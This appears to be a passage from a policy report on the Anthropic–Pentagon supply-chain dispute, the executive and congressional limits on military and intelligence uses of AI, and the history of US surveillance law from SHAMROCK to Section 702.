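The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the department had acted because of the company's "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential". The timing supports this finding, since Amodei had advocated AI regulation for years without losing any government work, and the break came the day after he rejected the term.

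But the government made a different argument in California. It told Lin that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", and she took this as a concession that signing the contract would not have spared the company. Both accounts could be true if the refusal was a sign of how Anthropic might behave later, because signing would then have lowered the risk without removing it. But if the refusal was such a sign, it is strange that Michael was trying to complete a contract with the company the day after Hegseth signed the determination.

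### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic because she thought its conduct fell outside the Act. She focused on the word "manipulate", which follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" in the definition. Courts often read a general word in a list in light of its neighbours, and both of the earlier terms describe hostile acts. Henderson concluded that "manipulate" means something intentionally subversive and deceptive. On that reading, the Act doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

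The ordinary meaning of the words supports the majority. Congress wrote "an adversary" in 2010 and "any person" in 2018, and presumably meant the change to matter. But the change doesn't settle the argument over "manipulate", because Congress could have wanted to cover domestic saboteurs without covering suppliers who openly set conditions. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to different threats.

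Henderson also wrote that Anthropic's replacement would face a choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated ...". The majority's reading has no obvious limit. Most software companies restrict how customers use their products and also update them, so an official could describe many of these companies as able to manipulate a product and deny some of its functions. The Act's other requirements, including a written finding that exclusion is necessary, might rule out frivolous cases, but judges who defer heavily to the Pentagon on security will rarely reject such a finding.

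### Where the cases stand

On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit. In the petition, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and Lin's judgment.

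By November 20, the full court had not decided whether to take the case. Morse predicted that day that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed panels that had sided with the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and the D.C. Circuit rarely grants requests for a full-court rehearing, but Anthropic's chances are better because the panel was split and its ruling affects every contractor.

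On April 2, the government appealed the March injunction in the California case. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, paused that appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Bot Mutiny's October coverage doesn't mention an appeal of the August judgment, but it cites WIRED's view that both decisions could face years of appeals.

For now, both decisions can apply. The D.C. Circuit judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. Civilian agencies may use Claude again, and defence contractors may use it for business unrelated to the Pentagon, but it remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain.

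The courts agree that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, but disagree about why it excluded Anthropic and whether it could do so without notice. The Supreme Court may eventually have to settle both points. Neither court decided whether the military should be able to use AI for mass surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Lin called the disagreement over these uses "an important public debate", but her rulings concern how the government treated one participant in it. Even if Anthropic won every remaining appeal, the Pentagon could still buy an unrestricted model from another supplier.

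### Whether a company can still insist on limits

The appeals ruling does not itself make company limits unenforceable, though it may have done so in practice if Henderson is right about the pressure on Anthropic's replacement. The majority did not cancel any contract term, so a limit that the Pentagon has already accepted still binds it. The department also accepted OpenAI's amended surveillance terms on March 2, the day before Hegseth signed the determinations against Anthropic, so it evidently doesn't regard every limit as a security risk.

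But the ruling could make a supplier afraid to enforce the limits it has. Suppose OpenAI found that Pentagon analysts were using its model to track Americans, and ended the service as its contract allows. The Pentagon would lose a product it relied on because the supplier objected to a use. An official could describe that as denying the product's function, particularly if government lawyers considered the tracking lawful. OpenAI would have a good defence, since the Pentagon had agreed to the term, but it would have to make it after being excluded.

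The ruling also gives suppliers more to lose by refusing the Pentagon's terms. They used to risk losing the contract, but now they also risk losing their place in other contractors' products, and those contractors may decide to avoid them altogether. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

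The cost of the surviving exclusion is harder to judge. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Those figures include the effects of the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, which Lin has blocked, so the exclusion alone should cost considerably less. Anthropic also had many other customers, whereas a smaller company that sold mainly to the military might not survive the same treatment and would probably give in much sooner.

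A company with an unusually good model keeps some bargaining power. In April, weeks after the designation, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model with strong cybersecurity abilities. According to news reports in the court record, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. Lin treated these contacts as evidence that the government didn't really fear sabotage. They also suggest that an agency that badly wants a model may find a way around an exclusion, though that helps little if the supplier's model is easy to replace.

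Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising their disputes with the department. That caution could outlast the effect on Anthropic. Trade associations had already told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. If suppliers keep their disputes private, the public will hear less about which limits the Pentagon has asked them to remove, and Congress will have less reason to ask.

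So the claim is close to true for a supplier that depends on defence work and faces a Pentagon determined to remove a limit, but false for one that can afford to stop selling to the military altogether. The Pentagon would have little to exclude such a company from. The company would have more to fear from Hegseth's other threat, to use the Defense Production Act, which exists to make companies supply what they would rather not.

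## Limits the executive sets for itself

If suppliers become afraid to insist on limits, more depends on the limits the government sets for its own staff. A president or a defense secretary can set a limit in a day, without a vote, and it can cover secret programmes that Congress could hardly describe in a public statute. Staff have strong reasons to obey, because superiors can discipline or dismiss them, and the armed forces can court-martial their members. But the official who set a limit can also withdraw it.

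### The 2024 list of prohibited uses

President Biden set the most detailed limits of this kind in October 2024. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, came with a separate framework for agencies. According to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, the framework regulated three categories of use: prohibited uses, high-impact uses and uses affecting federal personnel. Among other things, it prohibited agencies from using AI to:

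- profile or track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights
- infer a person's religion, race or political identity from biometric data alone
- make the final decision on someone's immigration status
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight
- take humans out of the president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

The first entry would have stopped an agency from building files on everyone at a lawful protest. But it used the word "solely", so an official who could name a second reason, such as a fear of violence, might have got around it. Some other entries added little, because the discrimination or suppression of speech they forbade was already illegal.

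President Trump withdrew all of this on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. The new memorandum forbids national security agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The last prohibition doesn't cover lawful surveillance that a superior has authorised. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that the memorandum gives agencies no list of prohibited uses and little guidance on how to protect rights. It also criticises the references to the privacy of "American citizens", because noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too.

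The memorandum gave officials 90 days, until September 3, to issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems, along with a classified annex. These documents may supply some of the detail missing from the memorandum. The annex could contain strict limits, but the public could not tell if a later version dropped them.

*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, is less critical than EPIC. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging technology, sees more continuity than change, because both memoranda hold human commanders responsible for how they use AI. He questions whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out the policy. His reading of continuity is fair for the parts about commanders, but it does not account for the list, which named some of the things they would be responsible for not doing.

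### What the government asks of suppliers

The Pentagon had started removing limits five months earlier. The strategy the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9 gave its acquisition office until July 8 to put standard "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Hegseth justified the strategy by calling military AI a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend). He also wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for the testing that Judge Lin treated as protection against a tampered model.

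The strategy also loosened the department's own rules. It created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to "waive non-statutory requirements", and it named testing and certification among the areas where rules cause delays. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering who negotiated with Anthropic, sets up the board. The board presumably can't waive a presidential order, but it could waive a requirement that exists only in the department's own policy at any monthly meeting. Together, the clause and the board remove the supplier's limits and weaken the department's, which leaves the law as the main remaining limit.

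Civilian agencies came close to getting a similar clause. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for the whole government, published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* explains that it would have overridden any conflicting commercial terms. The draft also barred a system from refusing requests because of its supplier's policies.

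GSA dropped both provisions in June. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that the revised licence covers only the purposes in each contract and the features a supplier sells commercially. The revision was still a proposal open for comment on June 17, when Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) appeared. The requirement to accept any lawful use is therefore a Pentagon rule, and GSA has moved away from applying it government-wide.

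NSPM-11, by contrast, requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of a system the military depends on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum. The memorandum never mentions usage policies, but Breaking Defense reads it as aimed at any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI, and at Anthropic in particular.

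An agency head can waive the rule for up to a year. Breaking Defense expects this to help the NSA keep using Anthropic's Mythos. The agency head must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum doesn't require anyone to tell Congress.

### The case for executive control

The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. Put together from its summary of that brief, its later statement on Judge Lin's ruling and the administration's own account, the argument is:

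1. People who use force on a country's behalf must answer to its voters.
2. The president and the officials he appoints do answer to them, and a supplier does not.
3. Military and intelligence operations need speed, secrecy and unity of command.
4. So no supplier may hold a veto over lawful operations.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 bases accountability on the chain of command, in which voters elect the president, who directs the soldiers. A supplier's veto breaks that chain. If a raid fails because a model refused a request, voters will blame a president who could not have prevented the refusal, and they cannot punish the company that could have. Alexander Hamilton made the general point in 1788 when he argued for a single president instead of a council, writing that sharing executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility".

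*AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026) argues on grounds of fairness that a company which sells into the defence market and presents itself as indispensable cannot then decide when the country may use its technology to defend itself. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he rejects a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

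Few people on either side of the dispute reject the first premise, but elections are a weak way to enforce it. Voters cannot judge secret government uses of AI, and they choose a president on many issues at once. Trump is in his second term and cannot run again, so voters can punish only his party.

The second premise rules out the company but doesn't favor the president over Congress, because voters elect Congress too. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and it forbids funding the army for more than two years at a time, so each new Congress has to decide again. The government's supporters don't seem to dispute this. Thayer (2026), in *In Claude We Trust?*, writes that setting the terms of war is a job for "our federal government, including Congress", and that worries about lawful mass surveillance belong in Congress, not in a contract dispute. Nguyen, who was the NSA's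 first chief responsible AI officer, also thinks Congress should have the authority to set the limits.

Speed and secrecy matter most once an operation is under way. They are much weaker reasons to let the executive write the general rules, which it or Congress can settle months earlier. Surveillance law already allows for both. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve a foreign intelligence wiretap immediately and apply within seven days to the special court, which sits in secret. A rule written in peacetime may still block a sensible response to an unforeseen attack, which is a reason for Congress to include emergency exceptions.

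The conclusion holds against a supplier that can switch a model off or wants to approve operations one at a time. But concluding that the executive alone should set the limits also requires assuming that it can fairly judge whether its own conduct is lawful. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the executive's own lawyers usually make that judgment, and even honest people tend to interpret rules in their own side's favor.

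### Checks inside the government

Defenders of executive control can reply that officials within the executive check one another. Inspectors general investigate their own departments, and government lawyers can tell a commander that an order is illegal. The congressional intelligence committees also see much of what the public cannot. These checks are substantial in principle, but they were in poor condition at the start of 2026.

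Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. In September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again. The Pentagon inspector general's office kept working, and in December 2025 it reported that Hegseth had broken department policy by sending details of planned strikes in Yemen from his own phone over Signal, a commercial messaging app. Hegseth had declined to be interviewed and kept his job. The investigation included the questions and judgment in Bovens's definition of accountability, but led to no formal consequence. A defense secretary can also halt an inspector general's investigation to protect sensitive operations or intelligence, as long as he tells Congress.

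Hegseth replaced the military's most senior lawyers in February 2025, saying that he did not want them to be roadblocks to the president's orders. Their successors may give equally good advice, but they know their predecessors were replaced. In January 2025, Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. The board entered 2026 with one member out of five, too few to conduct most formal business.

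The administration argues on principle that if the president can't remove an official, voters can't remove that official through him. But this argument undercuts the appeal to internal checks. An inspector general whom the president can dismiss at will is a weak check on him, and one he can't dismiss breaks the chain of command that justified executive control.

The congressional intelligence committees are outside that chain. The law requires the president to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and they can hold hearings and help cut budgets. But members who learn of a classified use they dislike generally can't tell voters about it. Horowitz sees a breakdown of trust between Congress and the White House over AI, and growing concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound by rules Congress sets.

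### What Congress has said about a use

How far a president can go without Congress depends largely on what Congress has already done. The standard test comes from the 1952 steel seizure case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. President Truman had seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, arguing that the army needed steel. Justice Robert Jackson voted against him and wrote in a separate opinion that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when Congress has opposed it. He put the seizure in the last group because Congress had provided other ways of handling strikes and had declined to authorise seizures.

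Suppose the Pentagon wants a model to search purchased location records and list every American who met a suspected foreign agent.

If Congress has approved such searches, the president acts with Congress's power as well as his own. A court would stop him only if the search violated the Fourth Amendment or another part of the Constitution. But approval often comes with conditions, and an official who ignores them may lose the benefit of that approval. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* likewise argues that the power to exclude risky suppliers is lawful and lasting only when officials make the findings Congress required.

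If Congress has said nothing, the search falls into what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends more on events than on settled theory. Purchases of location data are roughly in this position now. Congress's silence can help the president over time. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a presidential agreement that ended many Americans' lawsuits against Iran, partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. Government lawyers could argue that Congress has likewise accepted the data purchases by not restricting them. The argument is not very good, but an agency can call the search a lawful use once its own lawyers accept it.

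If Congress has forbidden the search, the president can win only by showing that the Constitution gives him a power that Congress may not restrict. The Supreme Court has rarely accepted such a claim, though it did so in 2015 in a case about recognising foreign governments. President George W. Bush's administration made that kind of claim to defend warrantless wiretapping. A president would have a better chance against a statute that dictated how to choose targets on a foreign battlefield than against one that protected Americans' location records at home. Justice Robert Jackson warned against letting a president use a war abroad to enlarge his power inside the country.

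A ban from Congress would therefore change the legal position more than any promise by the executive would. It would not guarantee a ruling, because someone would still have to find out about the search and bring a case, and a search is harder to notice than Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

### How long these limits last

Executive limits sometimes survive a change of president. President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 28 in January 2014, after the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about the agency's surveillance. It allowed agencies to use communications collected in bulk for only six purposes, including countering terrorism, espionage and cyberattacks, and it gave foreigners some of the privacy protections that Americans had. It was a rare American limit on what agencies do with data they already hold, but it was loose enough that an agency could have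 run a language model over the entire archive to look for terrorists.

Trump kept the directive throughout his first term. In October 2022 Biden replaced most of it with the stricter Executive Order 14086, which requires surveillance to be necessary and proportionate to a listed objective. The order also led to a Data Protection Review Court inside the Justice Department, which hears complaints from people in approved countries. A year into his second term, Trump had left this order in force as well.

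Within weeks of NSM-25's publication, Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) noted that nobody knew whether the incoming president would keep the memorandum.

| | Directive 28 | Order 14086 | NSM-25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued | January 2014 | October 2022 | October 2024 |
| What happened to it | Biden replaced most of it with stricter rules after almost nine years | In force in January 2026 | Trump rescinded it after 19 months |
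| Who can remove it | The president | The president | The president |
| How fast | A day | A day | A day |
| Cost of removing it | Trouble over data transfers from Europe | The same | Little |
| Would the public notice? | Yes for repeal, perhaps not for new purposes | Yes for repeal, perhaps not for new purposes | Yes, but part of its replacement is secret |

Since one person could remove any of the three in a day, the difference is most likely due to the consequences of removing each one. European law restricts sending personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down an arrangement for transfers to the United States that relied partly on Directive 28, because the directive gave Europeans no rights they could enforce in court. Biden wrote the 2022 order to secure a new arrangement. Thousands of American companies now depend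 on that arrangement and would quickly object if a president revoked the order.

Even so, the order is less durable than its survival suggests. It allows the president to add purposes for bulk collection, and to keep the additions secret if publishing them would endanger national security. It also relies on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to review how agencies carry it out, so Trump weakened the order without amending it when he removed the board's members. European governments and American exporters have a reason to object if he goes further. Nobody with comparable leverage had a stake in the ban on tracking people for exercising their constitutional rights, which disappeared with the rest of the 2024 framework.

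## What United States surveillance history shows about each kind of limit

The history of American surveillance since 1945 shows how well limits set by companies, the executive and Congress have worked. This history is an imperfect guide to AI because most of the programmes collected messages rather than analysing them, but limits on AI would depend on the same institutions.

### Thirty years of telegrams

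During the Second World War, military censors had access to all international telegrams. The Army wanted to keep part of that access in peacetime, so in August 1945 it sent two representatives to New York to ask the telegraph companies for help. An official at ITT "very definitely and finally" refused, according to the Church Committee, the Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. Western Union agreed to help unless the attorney general ruled the practice illegal. The representatives then went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company refusing to cooperate. ITT's president agreed the same day, on a similar condition, and so did RCA's.

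The companies' lawyers had all advised against taking part, because the Communications Act of 1934 prohibited telegraph companies from disclosing customers' messages. The committee found no proof that the attorney general gave the companies the assurances they wanted in 1945, but all three were taking part by October of that year.

Operation SHAMROCK lasted until May 1975. RCA and ITT gave the government nearly all their international telegraph traffic, and Western Union gave it part of its own. The NSA took over the programme in 1952. In the programme's last two or three years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

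Congress had a chance to authorise the programme. In 1947 the companies demanded protection from prosecution, and Defense Secretary James Forrestal promised it but warned that he could not bind his successors. The next year his office asked Congress to relax the 1934 Act. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the change in closed session, but not unanimously, and Forrestal's representative did not want a debate on the Senate floor. The bill went no further, and the government kept receiving the telegrams.

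The Church Committee disclosed at a public hearing in November 1975 that the companies had chosen to keep no documents about the arrangement. Later managers assumed the arrangement was valid because it already existed. Nobody at the three companies could recall asking what the NSA did with the telegrams. When RCA and ITT moved to magnetic tape in the 1960s, the NSA became able to sort messages by computer and pick out those of particular Americans. The companies still thought it was extracting only foreign traffic.

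Limits set by companies have a poor record in this history. ITT's refusal lasted three days at most, and when Western Union stopped taking part in 1972, the other two companies continued. A supplier that agrees to "any lawful use" of an AI model takes a similar risk, because it consents before anyone knows what the next version will make possible.

### The watch lists and the *Keith* ruling

From 1967 to 1973, other agencies gave the NSA lists of Americans whose international messages they wanted to read. The lists included peace activists and civil rights campaigners as well as suspected drug dealers. By 1973 the FBI alone had more than 600 people and organisations on them. The Church Committee concluded that at least two attorneys general and two defense secretaries had known in general terms that the NSA was monitoring Americans, and that none of them stopped it.

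In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled on warrantless wiretaps in a case that arose from the prosecution of three people for conspiring to destroy government property. The government argued that the president could authorise such wiretaps to protect national security. In the ruling, known as *Keith* after the trial judge, the Court held that he could not do so against domestic organisations. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that "unreviewed executive discretion may yield too readily to pressures to obtain incriminating evidence". The Court did not decide what the president could do about foreign powers and their agents.

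The FBI's director, Clarence Kelley, first argued that material from the NSA was not really electronic surveillance in the sense of *Keith*, because the NSA did not target individuals. This was hard to reconcile with the NSA's use of watch lists of names. In October 1973, Attorney General Elliot Richardson nevertheless told the FBI and the Secret Service to stop requesting such material. The NSA soon closed the watch lists.

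Executive limits therefore worked in this case, but only after a court ruling and when a criminal trial threatened to expose the programme. The committee noted that no statute prohibited the lists, so the NSA could bring them back whenever the executive told it to. The executive also did not reliably obey its own rules. From 1958, the directive governing the NSA's interception work excluded unencrypted written messages, which seems to include most telegrams, but SHAMROCK continued for another 17 years.

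The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) reported that agencies had investigated many Americans whom nobody suspected of a crime. It also found that presidents had given agencies firm orders to collect information on "subversive activities" but had not defined any limits until shortly before the report.

### What Congress built in 1978

Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) describes the ordinary procedure, which still applies to wiretaps inside the United States:

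1. An official applies for an order, with the attorney general's approval. The application describes the target, gives sworn reasons for suspicion, and proposes rules for limiting what the agency keeps about Americans.
2. A judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court considers it in secret and hears only the government's side. The chief justice picks the court's members, now 11, from among the ordinary federal trial judges.
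3. The judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses the phone line or account in question.
4. The order lasts for a fixed period, and the government has to apply again to extend it.

The Act requires probable cause that the target has ties to a foreign power, whereas an ordinary criminal warrant requires probable cause of a crime. The two standards overlap for Americans, because an American usually meets the Act's definition of a foreign agent through conduct that may be criminal. A judge also can't treat an American as a foreign agent solely for activities the First Amendment protects.

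In 1968 Congress wrote that its wiretap law did not limit the president's constitutional power to gather foreign intelligence. In 1978 it repealed that sentence and made FISA and the criminal wiretap laws the "exclusive means" of conducting the surveillance they covered. Under Justice Jackson's test, this moved warrantless wiretaps at home from the "zone of twilight", where Congress has not taken a position, to the "lowest ebb" of presidential power, where the president acts against Congress's will. Congress allowed surveillance without a court order for 15 days after a declaration of war. An official who deliberately ignored the Act faced up to five years in prison, and victims could sue for at least $1,000.

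From 1979 to 2012, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected only about a dozen of some 34,000 applications, though its judges often get the government to revise an application before ruling on it. The court can still be strict about details. ODNI (2026) reports that in February 2025 it refused to approve a new category of surveillance aimed at drug trafficking, because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not clearly state the higher standard for information about Americans. It approved the category in April, after the government amended the rules.

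### The programme that ignored the statute

On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept international calls and emails of people in the United States without court orders if it suspected a link to terrorism. He also let it collect telephone and internet records in bulk. John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, argued in legal opinions that FISA could not restrict the president in this field. The administration later also argued that Congress had permitted the programme when it authorised force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks.

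The government had a reasonable complaint about the statute. Message routing had changed since 1978, so an email between two foreigners might pass through a server in California and require an individual court order. But the administration chose not to ask Congress to fix this, even though it asked for many other surveillance powers that month.

In March 2004, new lawyers at the Justice Department decided that part of the programme was illegal. The acting attorney general, James Comey, would not certify it, and he and the FBI director, among others, were ready to resign. Bush changed the programme. This is probably the best example of an internal check working, but it took more than two years, happened in secret, and left most of the surveillance in place. The public learned of it in December 2005 from The New York Times, which had held the story for about a year at the administration's request.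 The White House moved the interception of calls and emails under the court's supervision in January 2007.

### Companies, and immunity for the ones that helped

AT&T and other large phone companies cooperated from early on. Qwest, a phone company in Denver, refused to hand over customers' call records. Its chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, asked whether the government had a warrant or other legal process and turned the request down when he learned that it had none, according to his lawyer. Later, while defending himself against insider trading charges, Nacchio claimed that the NSA had punished Qwest by withholding contracts. No court found the claim to be true, and a jury convicted him of insider trading. Qwest's refusal gave its own customers some protection but did nothing for customers of the other companies.

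By the time Yahoo resisted, there was a law it could challenge in court. A temporary statute of August 2007 let the government order companies to help it monitor foreigners abroad without individual court orders. Yahoo refused and argued before the surveillance court that the orders violated its users' Fourth Amendment rights. The government threatened to seek fines of $250,000 a day. Yahoo lost in 2008, both there and on appeal, and could not tell its users about the case for years. Still, the government had to defend its programme to judges, which it never had to do when ITT objected in 1945.

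Congress made the new approach more lasting in July 2008. Section 702 of the amended Act worked through yearly approvals:

1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence certified a category of foreign intelligence, such as terrorism, and wrote rules for choosing targets and handling data.
2. The surveillance court reviewed the rules but not the individual targets.
3. The government then directed companies to hand over the communications of foreigners whom it believed to be abroad.

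The NSA may not use Section 702 to target Americans, but it obtains their messages whenever they write to a target. ODNI reported 349,823 targets for 2025.

The same law gave the phone companies retroactive immunity. Customers had filed dozens of lawsuits over the warrantless programme. The Act required judges to dismiss a case if the attorney general certified that the president had authorised the company's help and that officials had told the company it was lawful. Supporters thought it unfair to ruin companies for trusting the government in an emergency, and feared that companies would hesitate to help in the next one. The drawback of the second argument is that hesitation is the main protection a company can offer its customers.

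This episode is the strongest evidence against relying on statutes. The president violated FISA for years, and Congress then legalised much of what he had done and protected the companies that had helped. But the Senate had to vote on the new law in public, where it passed 69 to 28, and the law also tightened some rules. Agencies now needed a court order to target an American abroad, and only an express statute could create another exception to FISA, so a vague authorisation of war would no longer be enough.

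### A programme that Congress defunded

Total Information Awareness is the closest precedent for using AI to analyse people's records. In 2002 DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, began developing software to search travel, purchase, medical and other records for patterns that might reveal terrorists. John Poindexter, a former national security adviser, ran the project. Critics objected that it would search everyone's records to find a few suspects.

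Congress restricted the project in February 2003 and withdrew its funding that September. The ban made an exception for certain foreign intelligence analysis tools, with the details in a classified annex. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in National Journal that key parts had moved to a research group at NSA headquarters under new names, including "Topsail" and "Basketball".

Congress's vote did more to end the office and its name than to end the technique, though the Pentagon did lose the single system that Poindexter had planned. Software is easy to move and rename, so a statute that defunded one AI product would have the same weakness.

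### A secret reading of Section 215

In 2001 Congress also expanded the government's power to obtain business records. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI ask the surveillance court to order a company to hand over "any tangible things" for a terrorism investigation. From 2006 the records had to be relevant to the investigation. In May of that year, the court accepted that practically all Americans' telephone records were relevant, because investigators could not find a suspect's unknown contacts without a complete set to search. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said.

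The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court later approved the bulk collection of phone records that Bush had started in 2001. Its judges renewed the approval about every 90 days, but none wrote an opinion explaining how the program fitted Section 215 of the Patriot Act until August 2013. Senator Wyden knew about the program but could only warn in 2011 that Americans would be "stunned" by how the government had interpreted the act. In March 2013 he asked Clapper, then the intelligence director, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered no. Three months later, newspapers published a court order to Verizon that Edward Snowden had leaked.

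As a Verizon customer, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) could now prove that the government had its records. In *ACLU v. Clapper*, a federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 had never authorised the programme and that the government's interpretation of relevance was "unprecedented and unwarranted". The judges rejected the government's argument that Congress had accepted this interpretation by renewing the section, because most members of Congress, and the public, had not known about it.

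Within a month Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order based on a specific person, account or device to get them. The Act also required the government to publish significant opinions of the surveillance court, at least in summary or with deletions. Section 215 lapsed in March 2020, and Congress has not revived it.

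The case shows that a statutory word like "relevant," which looked like a limit to people who read the law, may restrict an agency very little when only the government argues about its meaning.

### How the FBI's searches fell

Once the government has collected messages under Section 702, the FBI can search its share for a particular American without a warrant. For years its computers included this data in many searches by default. The Record's *New data shows increase in FBI searches of Americans' data last year* (2026) reports that agents looked for information on people at the 2020 George Floyd protests, people in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, and a member of the House Intelligence Committee. CyberScoop puts the number of improper searches in the hundreds of thousands.

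| Twelve months to November | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

Changes in counting explain only a little of the fall. Starting with its 2022 figures, the FBI counted a repeated search term only once. The table's figure for 2021 already uses this method, but the original figure was almost 3.4 million. From 2021 to 2022, the total fell by 94% under the old method and 96% under the new one. One investigation into foreign hackers accounted for about 1.9 million of the original 2021 searches, but the total still fell by more than 80% when those searches are excluded.

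The numbers can also be too high or too low. ODNI explains that if an agent runs 50 terms together and one concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50. But government lawyers discovered in 2024 that agents could use a filter in one FBI system to find particular people's messages without the system recording a search. AI could make the count even less useful, because it is unclear whether the FBI would record any search for Americans if a model read the whole collection and pointed out interesting ones.

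The largest fall in the FBI's searches for Americans came before Congress changed the law. In 2021 and 2022 the FBI altered its software so that agents had to choose to include Section 702 data, and it required lawyers to approve large batches of searches. A 2024 statute then made the opt-in setting a legal requirement and banned most searches intended only to find evidence of a crime. For each search for an American, it also required written reasons, approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and a Justice Department audit within 180 days. Searches fell by another 90% that year, but the law was in force for only part of it.

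Supporters of executive control can fairly claim the first fall as a success. But the FBI acted after the surveillance court had repeatedly criticised it, and with Section 702 due to expire at the end of 2023, it had a strong reason to show Congress that it could follow the rules. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, gives a compliance rate of 98.9% for searches that the Justice Department has reviewed since the 2024 reforms. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for tighter surveillance law, told CyberScoop "I don't think we know" what good the 2024 law has done.

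### What Congress did in 2026

The 2024 law extended Section 702 only until April 20, 2026. President Trump wanted to extend it for another 18 months without changes. Privacy-minded members of both parties wanted the FBI to get a warrant before searching the collected data for an American's communications. The government answers that a search collects nothing new and may help the person it concerns. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, in 2025 the FBI used 786 search terms mainly to protect the American concerned, such as a possible victim of a cyberattack, and 3,934 for people under investigation.

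In April the House rejected both a five-year renewal and the 18-month renewal Trump wanted, and Congress extended the law by ten days, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. On April 29 the House passed a three-year extension by 235 votes to 191, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries* (2026). The Senate would not take it up, so Congress extended the law by another 45 days.

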